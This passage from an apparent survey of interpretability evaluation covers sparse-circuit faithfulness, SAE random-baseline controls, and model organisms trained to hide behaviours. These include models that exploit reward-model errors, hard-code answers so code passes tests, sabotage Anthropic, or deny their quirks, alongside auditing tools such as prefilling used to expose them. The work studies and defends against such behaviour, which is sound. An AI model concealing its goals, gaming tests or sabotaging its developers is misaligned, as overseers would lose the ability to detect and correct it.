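Korznikov and colleagues used the same model to test superposition. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the associations of a typical dense neuron. One dense neuron combined body parts, verbs after "they", time expressions, and the words "again" and "in". The superposition hypothesis predicts such mixing in a compressed network. But the small layer had to copy a much wider one. A small model trained directly on the stories might learn broader features instead, as Cammarata's image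 networks did when he made them smaller.

### Readable circuits that may be wrong

Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", their model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. It kept 95% of this probability when all but eleven neurons were set to zero. Some of the eleven respond to words such as "something", others to hunger or to a named character, and the last few promote verbs. The researchers tried 15 more prompts and found similarly faithful circuits of at most 50 neurons for 14 of them.

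In 2025, Gao and colleagues obtained readable circuits in another way, by training transformers in which most of the weights are zero and then pruning away everything that a narrow task didn't need. In February 2026, a researcher who repeated this work confirmed that such models usually have smaller circuits than dense models with the same loss, and that the circuits look readable. But further tests suggested that the circuits can misrepresent what the full model does.

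One task was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence, which took a circuit of about ten nodes. The researcher then replaced the right answers with nonsense, using "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The model had never learned to do this, but pruning still produced a circuit with over 95% accuracy, using only about 30 nodes. In such cases, pruning creates a new mechanism from the model's parts.

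A part can also behave differently in a circuit than in the full model. In one circuit for the real pronoun task, an attention head attended equally to every word, whereas in the full model it focused on the name. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes were active almost only on names. In a circuit for choosing between a full stop and a question mark, one node distinguished questions from statements, which it did not do in the full model.

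Another test used a simplified version of IOI, with sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the right answer by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. These rules disagree when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. The researcher pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached a low loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer when the genders matched.

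The researcher set pruned activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their averages, so these tests do not directly refute that work. Zeroing made the circuits much smaller, but the researcher concedes that averages might have given more faithful ones. The results count against the pruning procedure, not training with sparse weights. Another researcher suggested removing many random or deliberately difficult combinations of the supposedly unimportant parts, which would make it harder for a circuit to depend on one particular set being absent.

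The Sparse Transformer's circuits could have the same fault, because Korznikov and colleagues also searched for small sets of neurons that preserve an answer when all the others are set to zero. They did find that removing the eleven neurons reduces the probability of "eat" to about a fifth of its normal value, and that strongly suppressing the hunger neuron makes "eat" less likely, so the neurons evidently matter to the full model. Researchers could test whether the neurons play the same roles in the full model by comparing each neuron's activations in the two settings, and by testing the circuit on new sentences about hungry characters.

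## Language models trained to hide a known behaviour

In the tests so far, researchers start with something a model visibly does, such as adding numbers or completing a sentence, and try to explain how it does it. Safety auditors often have a harder job, because a model may have a bias, a secret or a goal that rarely shows in ordinary conversation, and the auditor doesn't know what to look for. To practise on cases with a known answer, researchers train a language model to behave in a particular way, and often to deny doing so. They then ask an investigator, either a person or another AI model, to work out what the behaviour is. Researchers call the trained model a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. Researchers had earlier tried a similar approach with image recognition. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*,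 Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in a classifier, such as a smiley emoji that made it answer "bullfrog". They found that most of 16 methods for highlighting important pixels struggled to beat a simple edge detector.

### What the answer key contains

The researchers know the behaviour because they chose the training data, and they can measure how often the model shows it. They don't know how the model implements it. For example, one model described below has a slight preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. An investigator who reports this preference is right. If the investigator also claims that a particular SAE latent produces it, the training data can't confirm or refute that claim, so someone would have to test it by ablating the latent.

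Training may also have changed the model in unintended ways, and the original model already had quirks. An investigator who reports something unexpected may have found a real problem that isn't in the answer key.

### The auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of researchers who didn't know the objective then investigated the model with several techniques, including SAEs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective.

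Four teams are too few to compare techniques, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again, but an AI agent can start afresh as often as needed. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data solved the same game in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. When a second process pooled the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%. In one run, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by chatting with the model.

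Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the training-data search were both key to winning. This result is encouraging for interpretability, but it comes from a single model, which the researchers also used while developing the agent. Later tests on more models gave less favourable results.

### Secret words

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler test based on the party game Taboo. The researchers trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each to give hints about a secret word without saying it or confirming a correct guess. The word never appeared in the training data or prompt, so each model had to infer it from example hints.

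One of their two white-box methods was the *logit lens*, which takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the model's final step to it, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. The result is a list of likely next tokens. For the model whose word was "smile", the probability of "smile" peaked around layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote the word. The other method listed the SAE latents that were most active during the model's reply. These are the shares of the 20 models whose word each method found:

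| | Right at least once in ten attempts | Most frequent guess right |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Trick questions | 17.5% | 0% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, after three rounds of play | 70% | 60% |
| Another language model guessing from the hints | 95% | 80% |
| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | 35% | 25% |
| SAE, one guess per attempt | 35% | 10% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per attempt | 75% | 20% |
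| SAE, five guesses per attempt | 55% | 10% |

The white-box methods beat direct questions, but a model that guessed from the hints did best. The results with five guesses per attempt are inflated, because ten attempts can produce up to 50 candidate words, compared with ten for the model that read the hints. Cywiński and colleagues doubt that guessing from hints would work against a model actively hiding a goal, and they consider their task a proof of concept.

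In their next study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues added two other kinds of secret. One model follows an extra instruction written in Base64, an encoding that looks like gibberish, and never reveals what the instruction says. Another gives advice suited to a user of one gender while denying that it knows the user's gender. The auditor was a smaller language model.

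Some of the researchers' prompts were ordinary requests, and others pressed the model to reveal its secret. On ordinary requests, words and SAE descriptions drawn from the model's activations usually helped the auditor. As a control, the researchers drew the same kinds of information from the original model, which had no secret. This did not help the auditor except with the Base64 instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. Without this control, the auditor might have succeeded by reading meaning into any list of words.

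The models mostly refused to reveal the secret when pressed, and black-box methods worked better than white-box ones. One black-box method, *prefilling*, is to write the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Another is to ask the model to write the user's next message instead of its own. Both succeeded more than 90% of the time on the Base64 and gender models. Every method did badly on the Taboo models, although prefilling worked better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

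Cywiński and colleagues explain the weak white-box results by pointing out that a model can refuse a question without using its secret. The activations may then contain no trace of the secret, in which case a method that finds none is correct but fails the test, as with the carry in MIB. The answer key records what the model has learned rather than what it is representing when it refuses.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

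AuditBench has 14 hidden behaviours, each trained into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. Some are easy to notice, such as flattering the user. Others appear only in certain situations, such as giving nothing but praise to people who work at Anthropic, or hard-coding expected answers so that its code passes tests.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to have each behaviour using either *transcripts*, which are conversations that demonstrate it, or *synthetic documents*, which describe a fictional model that has it. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. In one version, they trained the models to imitate replies with the confession removed. In a stronger version, they also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

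The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most configurations, use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. Prefilling and similar black-box tools made no difference when the agent wrote its own prompts, but helped a great deal when a second language model wrote many varied prompts for it. The best of these tools had the model continue raw text without the usual chat formatting, and raised the success rate to 58.0%.

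The white-box tools did less well. They included SAEs, the logit lens, steering and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The average success rate on models trained with documents and the weaker protection against confessing was 46.9% with white-box tools and 40.2% with chat alone. The tools made little difference on models trained with transcripts and the same protection, and they made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger protection. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

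The 58.0% average hides an even larger difference between types of model. Raw text continuation succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups trained with documents, so it must have succeeded only about 31% of the time on the models trained with transcripts. This makes sense, because a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may write another one when given raw text to continue. Raw text continuation therefore partly reverses the method the researchers used to plant the behaviour. On the hardest group, which was trained with transcripts and had the stronger protection, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

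SAEs did help on one model, which opposes AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE latents, which pointed to regulation and criticism of government. But it found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with the best black-box tools.

Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a *tool-to-agent gap*, in which a tool supplies good evidence but the agent fails to use it. On the model that hard-codes answers to tests, an SAE latent for the input and output formats of programming competitions was active, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Some tools also misled the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. AuditBench therefore measures a tool and an investigator together, and a more capable investigator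 might learn more from the same SAE.

The success rates do not measure false alarms, because ten guesses were allowed and wrong ones carried no penalty. Measuring false alarms requires models with nothing planted in them. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two such models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the benign ones. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, so they were comparatively easy to catch. There were also only two benign models, and an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

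### Could the investigator have just asked?

Suppose a model recommends buying every used car and no new ones. An investigator sees a few of its decisions, along with the output of a white-box tool that highlights the word "used", and correctly guesses the rule. This doesn't show that the tool helped, because the investigator might have learned the rule without it by starting the model's reply with "Yes, because" and letting the model continue with "the car is used". *Pando* calls this problem the *elicitation confounder*.

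They also prove a limit on how much a tool can improve predictions. The limit applies to the best possible predictor of the model's answer about a new car, given the decisions seen so far, the model's explanation and the new car's details. Adding the tool's output can raise this predictor's accuracy only if the output carries further information about the answer. The gain is at most the square root of half that information, measured in nats (a yes-or-no answer with equally likely options carries about 0.69 nats).

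For example, suppose the decisions seen fit two rules equally well, "buy if used" and "buy if under $40,000". The next car is used and costs $50,000, so without an explanation the best predictor is right half the time. A tool that reveals the correct rule supplies 0.69 units of information. The limit on the gain in accuracy is then √(0.69/2) ≈ 0.59, or 59 percentage points, and the actual gain is 50. If the model has already explained truthfully that it buys used cars, the tool supplies no new information and the gain must be zero.

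### Seven hundred and twenty hidden rules

To separate the two sources of information, Pando controls what the models say about themselves. It trains 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions about buying cars, choosing films or violating a safety policy. Each input has ten named fields, such as a car's brand, price and condition. Each model follows its own randomly generated decision tree, which uses one to four of the fields.

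A third of the models learned to follow each answer with a truthful explanation. Another third learned to give a confident explanation based on fields that do not affect the decision. The rest learned only the answers, and their explanations were mostly empty or invented.

The investigator sees ten inputs with the model's decisions, and in most configurations one extra source of information about those same inputs. GPT-5.1 uses this material to write down a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 new inputs. These are the percentages of the models' decisions that the investigator predicted correctly:

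| Information available | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Plus the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plus plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Plus SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Plus logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
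| Ten decisions only, decision-tree search | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Plain gradients measure how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if an input token's vector changed slightly. *Relevance patching* uses a modified version of this calculation to estimate each token's contribution. These two were the only white-box methods that reliably helped, adding about 3 to 5 points when explanations were absent or false. SAE latents, the logit lens and circuit tracing never added more than half a point, and circuit tracing sometimes made results worse.

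The middle column shows the elicitation confounder. Relevance patching scores 6.4 points higher than the ten decisions alone but 2.4 points lower than reading the model's truthful explanation. It would look like a success in a study that made only the first comparison.

The last row gives the results of a program that generates many decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten decisions, and takes a vote among the rest. The program uses no internal information, but it is given the fact that the rule is a small decision tree, which a real auditor would not know in advance. When explanations were false, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. Much of the white-box gain was therefore available from the ten decisions, but GPT-5.1 failed to extract it.

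White-box information was more useful for finding which fields matter. Without explanations, the average F1 for identifying the right fields was 78.4% with relevance patching, 68.0% with the tree search and 61.6% for GPT-5.1 with the ten decisions alone. But a tree with four fields contains 15 separate tests, and ten decisions are too few to determine them all, even when the fields are known. For these trees, relevance patching raised accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%.

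### What the tools respond to

One of the simplest models in Pando follows the rule about used cars. Pando shows what several tools produced for this model when the input was a used white 2016 BMW priced at $37,259. Relevance patching gave the highest score to the car's condition (7.85), with price close behind (6.82). The logit lens showed the model's answer, "yes", in the later layers, but not the reason for it. The SAE output, even after filtering for relevant words, included latents for the condition of items, the BMW brand, car models and vehicle safety. These latents all fit the input, but nothing marked condition as the one that mattered.

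The designers found the same pattern in the other car models. With relevance patching, whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in its score, beyond what the field's name and value explained. With the logit lens, it accounted for 2%, while the field's name alone accounted for 47%. Scores based on SAE latents were no better than chance at separating fields in the rule from the others.

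Pando suits gradient methods particularly well. Every fact the rule depends on appears as a word in the prompt. The investigator needs to know which of those words affect the answer, and gradient methods measure almost exactly that. They would be less useful for finding the secret word in a Taboo model, because that word isn't in the prompt, but the logit lens sometimes finds it. Pando is therefore good evidence that SAE latents and the logit lens don't reveal which inputs drive a decision, but weaker evidence about what else they can reveal.

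Pando, like InterpBench, treats failure in a simple setting as a bad sign for harder ones. One possible objection is that the SAEs came from the original Gemma model and might lack latents for anything the extra training added. Pando partly addressed this by mixing general text into the training of some models to keep their activations closer to the original, but this didn't help. An AI agent also spent about 25 hours trying 78 variations of the investigator, including some with SAE latents and attention weights. The best version was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than relevance patching.

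### Traces left by narrow training

In other cases, white-box methods may do well because of how the researchers trained the model. Researchers usually make model organisms by *narrow fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a small range of data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can leave obvious traces in the model's activations, even when the model processes unrelated text.

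They gave the original model and the fine-tuned model the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted one model's activation from the other's and averaged the result over all the texts:

δ = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation).

They then translated δ into words with the logit lens and a similar method, and added it to the model's activations to see what the model would write. One model had been trained on false facts about baking cakes, and its δ produced words such as "culinary". Another had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. When the researchers amplified its δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about coffee and cats.

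An agent based on GPT-5 used this information to guess what 33 model organisms had learned. With up to five prompts to each pair of models, it identified the general topic or aim for 91% of them. An agent without the traces did so for 39%, with 50 prompts. Only 30% of the first agent's results scored highly for detail, so the traces reveal the topic much better than the specific facts. The second agent could chat with the models but didn't have the automatically generated prompts that worked well in AuditBench, so the comparison probably overstates the advantage of examining the models' internals.

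Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by favouring cakes whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along δ with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them, which suggests that the constant bias towards cakes had made those two worse at predicting ordinary text.

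Adding ordinary text to the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. Even one piece of ordinary text for every ten training documents made a large difference, and with equal amounts the agents could no longer reliably identify the topic. But some models also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues conclude that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models that acquire a behaviour during broad training.

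This problem had already affected a published result. In an early draft of their second study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and gender models without unrelated data, and white-box methods were unrealistically effective on the Taboo models. They added ten times as much unrelated chat data for the final version, and white-box methods largely lost their advantage at eliciting the Taboo models' secrets.

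### The same behaviour, trained seven ways

Models trained in different ways can also differ in how strongly they show a behaviour, and a stronger behaviour should be easier to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this difference in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They made 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the amount of training data and the learning rate so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Most models' rates were within 6 percentage points of their reference model's rate.

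Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods. Six added the quirk by training a finished model on documents, transcripts or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without unrelated data. The seventh was meant to be more realistic. The researchers altered part of OLMo 2's original preference data to build in the quirk, then reran that stage of training. They could do this because OLMo 2's developers have published all its training data.

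They then looked for the quirks with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers. The results varied widely between models with the same quirk, and a training method that made one quirk easy to find could make another hard. Quirks were usually among the hardest to find in models trained with the more realistic method. With activation oracles, investigators identified the quirk about 11% of the time in those models, compared with 41% across all the trained models.

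Distillation made the quirks even harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 student models on the responses of other models that had the quirks, and each student had a different base model from its teacher. With activation oracles, the average success rate was 16.3% for students of the trained models: 28.9% when the teacher had learned from transcripts, 21.7% when it had learned from documents, and 5.6% when it had learned from pairs of answers. One possible reason is that students are trained on their teachers' ordinary-sounding replies, not on the unusually narrow documents or conversations that the researchers wrote.

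Changing the order of the training data made little difference, at least for the cake quirk, so the variation isn't just random noise from training. The source of the data mattered much more. Submarine models trained on newly generated examples were generally harder to interpret than those based on existing data, even though they mentioned submarines equally often.

Szablewski and colleagues' results on unrelated data conflict with those of Minder and colleagues. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and about as hard in four. The studies may disagree partly because Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to restore the behaviour. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, unrelated data sometimes weakened what the models learned, which could have made the traces fainter. This explanation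 is only a guess, because the two studies also used different models and behaviours.

The prompts used to test the activation oracles had nothing to do with the quirks. A model that mentions submarines only in military discussions may not represent them when someone asks about gardening. A low score could therefore mean either that the oracle missed something or that there was nothing to find on that prompt. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger faces the same difficulty, but running the tools on military prompts too would make them easier to judge.

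The models have only about a billion parameters, and their quirks are harmless, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models. More generally, AuditBench, Pando and the Taboo models each use only one or a few ways of planting a behaviour. A detection rate measured on one of them may not hold for the same behaviour trained differently, let alone for behaviour that nobody planted. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in many ways, including distillation, and reporting how often each model shows its behaviour.

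## Testing the scores with random controls and dictionaries of known quality

Most of the tests so far use a score to judge a method, but the score can also be wrong. Researchers can check the score on cases where they know the answer. It should be low when there is nothing to find, and no explanation should score higher than one known to be perfect.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They tested 8,064 small volumes, called voxels, for a change in signal between the photographs and the rest periods. They counted a voxel as active if a change that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. That rule should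 produce about eight false positives in 8,064 tests, but it produced 16, including a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity. Neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, so false positives tend to clump together and look like an active region.

Two standard corrections for multiple tests removed all 16, even with limits five times looser than usual. Every major software package already included such corrections. But Bennett and colleagues surveyed brain-imaging studies from 2008 for the journal version of their paper, and 26% of those in *NeuroImage* hadn't used one.

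Interpretability researchers also search through many candidates, such as the tens of thousands of latents in an SAE. But correcting for the number of tests fixes only the simplest errors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that in the harder cases, effects are much larger than chance but no larger than those in a network with random weights.

### Networks that have learned nothing

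A saliency map colours the pixels of an image by their apparent importance to a classifier's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones and computed the maps again. The maps could still look plausible, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts. A map that mostly traces the outlines of objects would look sensible for any network, so a person's impression that it highlights the right things is a poor way to score it.

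In 2019, Hewitt and Liang devised a control for probes that randomises the labels instead of the network. Their *control tasks* give each word an arbitrary category, so "dog" might always be in category 7 and "run" always in category 3. The network was not trained on these categories, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's category. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a simple probe for parts of speech scores 95% on the real task and 70% on the control, while a more flexible probe scores 97% and 93%. The flexible probe is more accurate but less selective, and its result is weaker evidence about the network because it could have memorised each word's part of speech.

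Random networks help to answer a different question, which is whether training put the information there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. The researchers train a probe on the real network and on B copies with random weights, then calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 100 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The test was applied to BERT, an early language model, using probes that predict whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a probe can still detect words like "terrible". For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

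A layer that fails this test may still contain the information, but the probe's accuracy is not good evidence that training added it. The choice of control matters too. In a test on Pythia-160M, the researchers randomised the transformer layers but kept the trained embeddings. A probe explained about 45% of the variance in the locations of places from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the last random layer. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so they had added some geographical structure.

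### SAEs on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and several kinds of random copy. Some copies had new weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, and others were the Pythia models before their first training step. In another control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise, so the same token had a different vector every time it appeared.

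They then measured *auto-interpretability*, with a test like the one used on the Sparse Transformer's neurons. A language model describes each latent, then uses the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages are ones that activate the latent. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models.

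The noise control shows that the high scores aren't just the result of lenient scoring. A random network still turns the token "dog" into a fairly consistent vector, so an SAE can devote a latent to it, and "fires on the word dog" correctly describes that latent. The high scores therefore show that the descriptions fit the latents, but they aren't evidence that the network has learned something interesting.

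Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve sparse structure that is already in the text. If an activation is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The features have new directions, but z is unchanged, so the same few features are active. In small experiments, random networks also made inputs without any such structure easier to describe sparsely. The researchers leave open which effect matters more.

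The entropy of the tokens on which a latent fires did separate trained from random models. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models but not the random ones, which suggests that the later layers of trained models have more abstract features. The noise control also had high entropy, so the measure is useful only alongside a check that the latents have a clear meaning.

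SAEs on chess models had shown a much clearer difference in coverage between trained and untrained models. Heap and colleagues think this is because useful chess concepts are not necessarily rare, unlike many concepts in language. The scores also differ, since coverage requires a latent to match a property on a fixed list, whereas auto-interpretability allows any pattern a language model can describe.

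### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent fires, and its decoder holds the directions that the latents write. The researchers trained three restricted versions:

- In the *frozen decoder* version, the directions that latents write stay random, and only the encoder learns.
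- In the *frozen encoder* version, the directions that latents read stay random, while the decoder and the firing thresholds learn.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder* version, each direction that a latent writes can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The paper's summary compares restricted and fully trained SAEs on three tasks. The scores are 0.87 and 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 for recognising a concept from a single latent, and 0.73 and 0.72 for editing facts about cities and other entities with RAVEL. These numbers come from different restricted versions, however. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of Gemma-2-2B are more mixed:

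| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No restricted version matched the trained SAE on every test. The soft-frozen decoder matched it on editing but scored 0.13 lower on probing with five latents. The frozen decoder came closest on probing, but its editing score was not far above 0.5, the score for leaving the model unchanged.

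Across two SAE designs and three model layers, fully trained SAEs significantly outperformed the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per version, so the nonsignificant results are weak evidence that the SAEs were equally good. The paper's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. The evidence better supports its narrower conclusion that a probing score of 0.72 is not enough to show that a trained SAE has found the model's features, since an SAE with random directions scores 0.69.

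The close editing scores in a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B don't show that random parts work well, because even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 and were barely making successful edits. One frozen-decoder SAE for Llama explained none of the variance and scored 0.50 on probing, which is chance, but it still got 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

### How random are the baselines?

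An obvious objection is that partly trained SAEs are not random. The objection is strongest for the soft-frozen decoder. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so a random starting direction w₀ is almost at right angles to any particular feature f, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. Training could move the latent's direction to

w = 0.8w₀ + 0.6f.

This direction satisfies the rule because its similarity to w₀ is still about 0.8. But its similarity to f is now about 0.6, roughly 30 times the typical chance value. A soft-frozen latent can therefore capture much of a feature without matching it exactly.

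Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction having a similarity of 0.8 or more to a given feature is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. The soft-frozen SAE therefore almost certainly can't copy the feature, but its directions may no longer be essentially random. When the researchers tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, editing scores fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and single-latent probing scores from 0.66 to 0.64, which they regard as largely stable. Even the tighter limit allows a similarity of about 0.31 to a feature.

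The frozen decoder answers the objection better because its directions can't move, but its encoder still learns when to use each one. In the version with the best probing score, the researchers also drew the random directions to match the overall spread of real activations. The frozen encoder has the opposite limitation, since its decoder still learns.

Probing also gives random latents a good chance of success. The researchers use labelled examples to pick the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, and with that many directions, some are likely to overlap with the concept by accident. This resembles the search through the salmon's voxels, except that the overlap between a fixed direction and a concept is real. The latent therefore continues to work on new text, and a correction for multiple tests would not remove the overlap.

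### Six measures of SAE quality

David Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026) includes a control in which both the encoder and the decoder are random. It is part of an audit of six measures in SAEBench. The audit leaves out absorption because that score diagnoses one fault, not overall quality. The six measures are:

- *Sparse probing* measures how accurately a classifier can recognise a concept, such as French text, from a few latents.
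- *Sae-probes* is a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five, and more careful training of the classifiers.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) switches off the latents most important for recognising one category, such as nurses, and checks whether this harms recognition of that category more than of others, such as teachers.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, for example with only male doctors, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents linked to gender are switched off.
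- *Auto-interpretability* and *RAVEL* are the description and editing tests already used above.

Chanin compared a trained SAE with the fully random one, adjusted to have the same average number of active latents. He also tested a copy of the trained SAE with a shuffled decoder, so that each latent fired on the same inputs as before but wrote another latent's direction.

| | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
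|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The fully random SAE did worse on every measure, so the scores do respond to training. This supports the objection to partly trained baselines. But 0.74 on probing is well above chance, and someone who saw only that number might think the SAE was weak but working. The shuffled decoder scored as well as the original on the first three measures, which use only the encoder, so someone who wants to steer a model with an SAE's directions can't rely on them.

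### Repeating the test and watching training

Chanin also ran each measure five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The SAE didn't change, so any difference between the runs was noise. From the standard deviation s of the five scores, he calculated how far apart two SAEs must be, with one run each, before the difference is reliable at the usual 95% level:

smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s.

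For sae-probes with five latents, this came to 0.008. TPP at its usual setting, which switches off ten latents, averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010. Its smallest reliable difference was therefore about 0.039, which is larger than the average score.

Chanin then trained four quite different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at 28 points during training. With 500 latents switched off, both TPP and SCR fell as training continued. SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs at its usual setting of ten latents. Chanin considers these declines clearly wrong, because they imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin is probably right, but the declines alone don't prove that the scores are wrong. Matching pursuit SAEs showed that an SAE can reconstruct activations better while representing the planted features worse, so more training might not always improve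 the features.

Small design changes were much harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished differences between the variants from noise with any confidence. Four of these measured reconstruction, and the others were RAVEL and two settings of sae-probes. For several scores, including sparse probing with one latent, a different variant scored best with each set of starting points. Researchers usually compare SAEs that differ by about this much, so some published improvements may be due to chance.

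### Ranking a perfect dictionary

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin used the artificial activations from SynthSAEBench, where he could calculate each SAE's true quality. He trained 35 SAEs, using five designs at seven sparsity levels. He also built a perfect SAE, whose 4,096 latents had the exact directions and activations of the first 4,096 planted features.

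He then created artificial versions of three measures. In sparse probing, for example, each task is to determine whether a particular feature is active, or whether either of two features is. Auto-interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, so he couldn't test them this way.

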